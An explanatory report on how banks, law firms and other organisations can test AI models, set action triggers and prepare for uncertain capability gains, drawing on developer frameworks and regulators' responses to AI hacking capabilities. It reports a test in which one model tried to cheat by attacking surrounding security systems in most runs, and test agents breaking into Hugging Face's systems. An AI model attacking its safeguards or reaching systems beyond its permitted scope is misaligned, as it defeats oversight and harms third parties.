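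A law firm can do something similar by having a few experienced lawyers spend a day or two with each new model, trying work they think it can't do. If the model succeeds at a task, the firm can add ten tasks of the same kind to its private set. The trial alone would be weak evidence, because people remember impressive successes and each lawyer tries different things.

Trials can also test people and models together. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). But the randomised trial of novices doing the laboratory work itself found no significant benefit. A hospital or research laboratory should therefore test the part of the job it cares about.

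Usage records can suggest where to look. The institute classified over 1,000 public software connections that let AI agents use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let agents take actions such as transferring assets, as well as read data. These records don't measure how well the agents did the work. Inside a bank, a more useful sign might be that analysts have stopped rewriting the AI's drafts of credit reports. The model may have improved, or the analysts may have become less careful. Blind marking of a few dozen drafts would help the bank find out which.

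## How should an organisation prepare when the field and date are uncertain?

An organisation that can't predict which field AI will change next can still decide in advance how it will respond to a test result. It can pay now for preparation that would help in any field, and put off more expensive, field-specific preparation until a test result triggers it. This works only if the warning comes early enough. In the two cybersecurity cases below, outsiders had several weeks' warning mainly because a developer held back its model.

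### From a test result to a decision

A trigger is useful only if somebody has to act on it. A bank that tests AI on its own credit files could write down the following before the next model comes out:

| Part of the decision | Example for a bank |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A new model completes 25 of 50 private credit files, and about half of a fresh set |
| Owner | The head of credit review, with a named deputy |
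| Action | Start a three-month trial within four weeks, in which analysts check every report |
| If the result is unclear | Start the trial anyway after ten working days |
| Review | After six months, or at the next major model if that comes sooner |

The fresh set guards against false alarms. Without the rule for unclear results, the bank could go on discussing them until the next model came out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule for training runs. If OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

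The score at which an organisation should act depends on how long the action takes. Suppose a bank needs nine months to redesign its credit reviews and can use a model only once it succeeds 80% of the time. If models improve at the bank's work as fast as they do at METR's software tasks, the bank should start the redesign when they succeed about 50% of the time. If they improve as slowly as they do at the tasks in the MIT survey, the bank can wait for a higher score.

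### Preparation that helps in any field

Some preparation keeps its value wherever the next capability appears:

- Review capacity: staff with the time and training to check AI's work.
- Access controls: limits on which files and systems an AI agent can reach.
- Audit records: a log of what the model received and did, and who approved the result.
- Flexible contracts: the right to change models without replacing the software around them.

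Access controls are valuable because a firm can't know how each new model will behave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models faced extremely hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, tried this in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary office work is probably much lower. But limiting agents' access would give a firm some protection with either model.

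Flexible contracts matter because a developer can change what a model is allowed to do. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company's own software calls the model, the task stops. A law firm that uses its own software to run contract reviews through the model might then need another model at short notice.

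Other preparation serves only one field. Preparing for AI in credit reviews, for example, could include retraining analysts, connecting a model to loan records and rewriting the rules for approving a loan. Most of that spending would be wasted if AI became good at contract law instead. A private test set also serves one field, but it costs much less than those steps, so it makes sense to build one first.

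### When does readiness pay?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how likely a capability has to be before preparation is worthwhile. Suppose being caught unprepared in a field costs 12 units, readiness in one field costs 1 unit a year, and shared readiness for five fields costs 3. Suppose also that readiness prevents the whole loss.

| Preparation | Yearly cost | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
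|---|---|---|---|
| One field with a 15% yearly chance | 1 | 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 | 0.8 |
| One field with a 5% yearly chance | 1 | 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Five fields with chances of 15, 5, 5, 5 and 5% | 3 | 0.35 × 12 = 4.2 | 1.2 |

Preparing for one field is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a new capability appearing there is above 1/12, or about 8%. The organisation only needs to judge whether the chance is above that figure. Preparation shared across all five fields is worthwhile even though four of them wouldn't justify it on their own.

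The assumption that readiness avoids the whole loss favours shared readiness. General review staff and good records would help a bank when AI learns credit analysis, but probably less than a redesigned credit process would. If shared readiness avoided only 70% of the losses, it would cost 3 units and save only 2.9. It would have to avoid more than 90% of the losses to do better than preparing only for the most likely field.

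A trigger adds the option of waiting. Suppose testing costs 0.2 units a year for each field and gives enough warning six times in ten, and the organisation pays for readiness only when the trigger goes off. In a field with a 5% chance, this saves 0.6 × 0.05 × (12 − 1), or 0.33 units, so testing pays although immediate readiness doesn't. In a field with a 15% chance, the net benefit is 0.79 units, almost exactly the same as preparing at once. If the warning came in time less often than that, preparing at once would be better. (These figures ignore the cost of false alarms.)

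### What if several fields advance at once?

Shared readiness costs less because the fields share the same people, but several fields may need those people at once. Suppose the shared team can cope with only one newly changed field a year. If each field's chance of advancing is independent of the others, at least one field will advance in about 31% of years. The team will avoid an expected loss of 0.31 × 12, or about 3.7 units a year, which is still more than its cost of 3.

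If the same AI releases drive advances in all five fields, the fields might all advance together in 5% of years, only the likeliest might advance in another 10%, and none in the rest. Each field has the same yearly chance as before, but the team is useful in only 15% of years and avoids just 1.8 units. That no longer justifies the team, because when all five fields advance together, four go without reviewers.

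Whether AI capabilities jump in several fields at the same release affects how many people an organisation should train, even if it doesn't change the forecast for any one field. Since nobody has measured this well, it would be sensible to train some staff who can move between fields and to decide in advance which work will wait.

European banks faced a shortage of this kind in 2026, although it arose within cybersecurity. They needed the same specialists to fix security flaws and to answer their supervisors' questions. *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter to the European Central Bank (ECB) from AFME, a lobby group for large banks, asked the ECB to delay inspections and cancel a questionnaire so that these specialists could work on urgent fixes. AFME's members would benefit from lighter supervision anyway, but the ECB accepted part of the argument and moved the questionnaire's deadline from September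 2026 to February 2027.

### Did developers' triggers come before the capability?

OpenAI defined the dangerous capability levels that trigger safeguards well before any of its models reached them, publishing the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, and as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. An internal safety group recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide.

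A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the framework's High level vague and its Critical level extremely high. It also warns that AI could greatly help human hackers before it automates their work.

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High level of cyber capability, but expected such capabilities to keep growing rapidly. On 5 February 2026, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* announced the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three tests used as early warnings.

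The difference between models on either side of a trigger can be very small. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, one of the tests OpenAI uses to measure consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a gap of about one of the test's 34 challenges. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but an organisation that sets a trigger should expect some models to fall this close to it. When it is unclear whether a model has reached the trigger, acting as if it has is reasonable if the burden of acting is small compared with the possible harm.

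The Critical level came less than seven months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

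The trigger therefore existed before the capability, but it was activated only after OpenAI had a model that probably had the capability. People outside the company were first warned 27 days before the release. OpenAI also hadn't written part of its response in advance. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI was still defining and introducing stronger security requirements in August 2026, and it now plans to revise the framework.

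A capability level can also miss a danger that comes from how people run a model. In July 2026, before OpenAI had judged any model Critical, agents in one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. This suggests the problem was partly that OpenAI hadn't applied those safeguards to the test, which a trigger for public release wouldn't have fixed.

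In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could. In the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models gave novices no significant benefit, which suggests that Anthropic may have added the safeguards before the capability arrived. But that result came out only in 2026, and acting too late could have done far more harm than acting early.

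### How banks responded to Claude Mythos Preview

Banks had to respond to an AI hacking capability that most of them couldn't test. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies so that they could fix flaws before similar models became available. It described the model's hacking skill as a by-product of general training. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase was in this group. On 7 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several other large banks to a private meeting about the risk. The Bank of Canada met its country's main lenders three days later.

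Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* proposes a set procedure for meetings about cyber risk from frontier AI. That would be an improvement, because regulators arranged this one at short notice and most banks weren't there.

Public guidance took longer. On 15 May the FCA, a UK financial regulator, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They judged that frontier models could already do more in cybersecurity than a skilled practitioner, and told firms to find and fix flaws faster, but said they were not introducing new expectations. According to American Banker's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, US regulators had published nothing equivalent at that point. An ECB official told banks that not having access to Mythos was no excuse for inaction, since criminals might soon have it.

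On 7 July, the ECB formally asked banks to submit action plans by 31 October, setting out resources, responsibilities and timelines (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The request went to 110 banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). It contained most of what a good trigger needs, but the ECB made it after the event that should have activated the trigger.

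Nearly seven months passed between the Washington meeting and the deadline for the plans, about as long as OpenAI's models took to go from High to Critical. Wider access to Mythos was due much sooner. A Senate Banking Committee letter to Bessent (2026) cites a Reuters report of 28 May that Anthropic would release the model in the coming weeks. Banks could have started preparing before the ECB asked them to, so the deadline doesn't show when they were ready.

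Banks also had old problems to fix. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. Many of these deficiencies probably predate Mythos, because in her letter Buch told banks to fix faults that earlier inspections had found.

The warning reached banks after the capability existed but before most attackers could use it. Banks had this time because Anthropic chose to limit access. A bank can't rely on every developer to do the same, and it can't test a model it can't run, so it needs some triggers for action based on outside events. For example, it could convene its security team within a day whenever a developer restricts a model because of its hacking ability.

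### How much time does slow adoption give?

Organisations often take years to use what AI can already do. In computer and mathematical jobs, there is a wide gap between exposure ratings and Claude usage. This gap is only a rough measure of the lag, but it suggests that if a bank finds a new capability in its tests, its competitors usually won't all have adopted it a month later.

But averages can hide much faster change. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. Slow adoption also helps an organisation only when the organisation itself decides when to adopt. A law firm that takes two years to introduce AI for its own contract reviews may face opponents in court who already use it, and attackers can use AI against a bank before the bank has approved its own purchase.

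Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, but that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A company faces a similar choice. If it builds its processes around one year's best legal model, it may find it hard to switch to a better one the next year.

Banks now face both risks as they replace their encryption with methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Boston Consulting Group estimates that an orderly change would cost the world's banks about $12 billion and a rushed one up to $25 billion, according to a Bulgarian report citing the Financial Times, БНТ Новини's *ЕЦБ призовава банките да ускорят мерките за киберсигурност*. Regulators had set 2035 as the deadline, and only 8% of 85 EU banks surveyed had a plan for the change. Then Anthropic announced that its AI had found an algorithm relevant to the mathematics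 behind two of the new standards. On 2 December 2026 the Bank of England told lenders to switch as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026).

Anthropic says its finding is theoretical and poses no immediate threat. But if someone later turned it into a practical attack, banks that had already adopted those standards might have to change again. By the consultants' figures, repeating the whole change would cost about $12 billion, and rushing it would add as much as $13 billion. Moving early is therefore better unless banks are more likely to have to repeat the change than to have to rush it. They can lower the cost of a repeat by building systems that let them replace only the encryption method.
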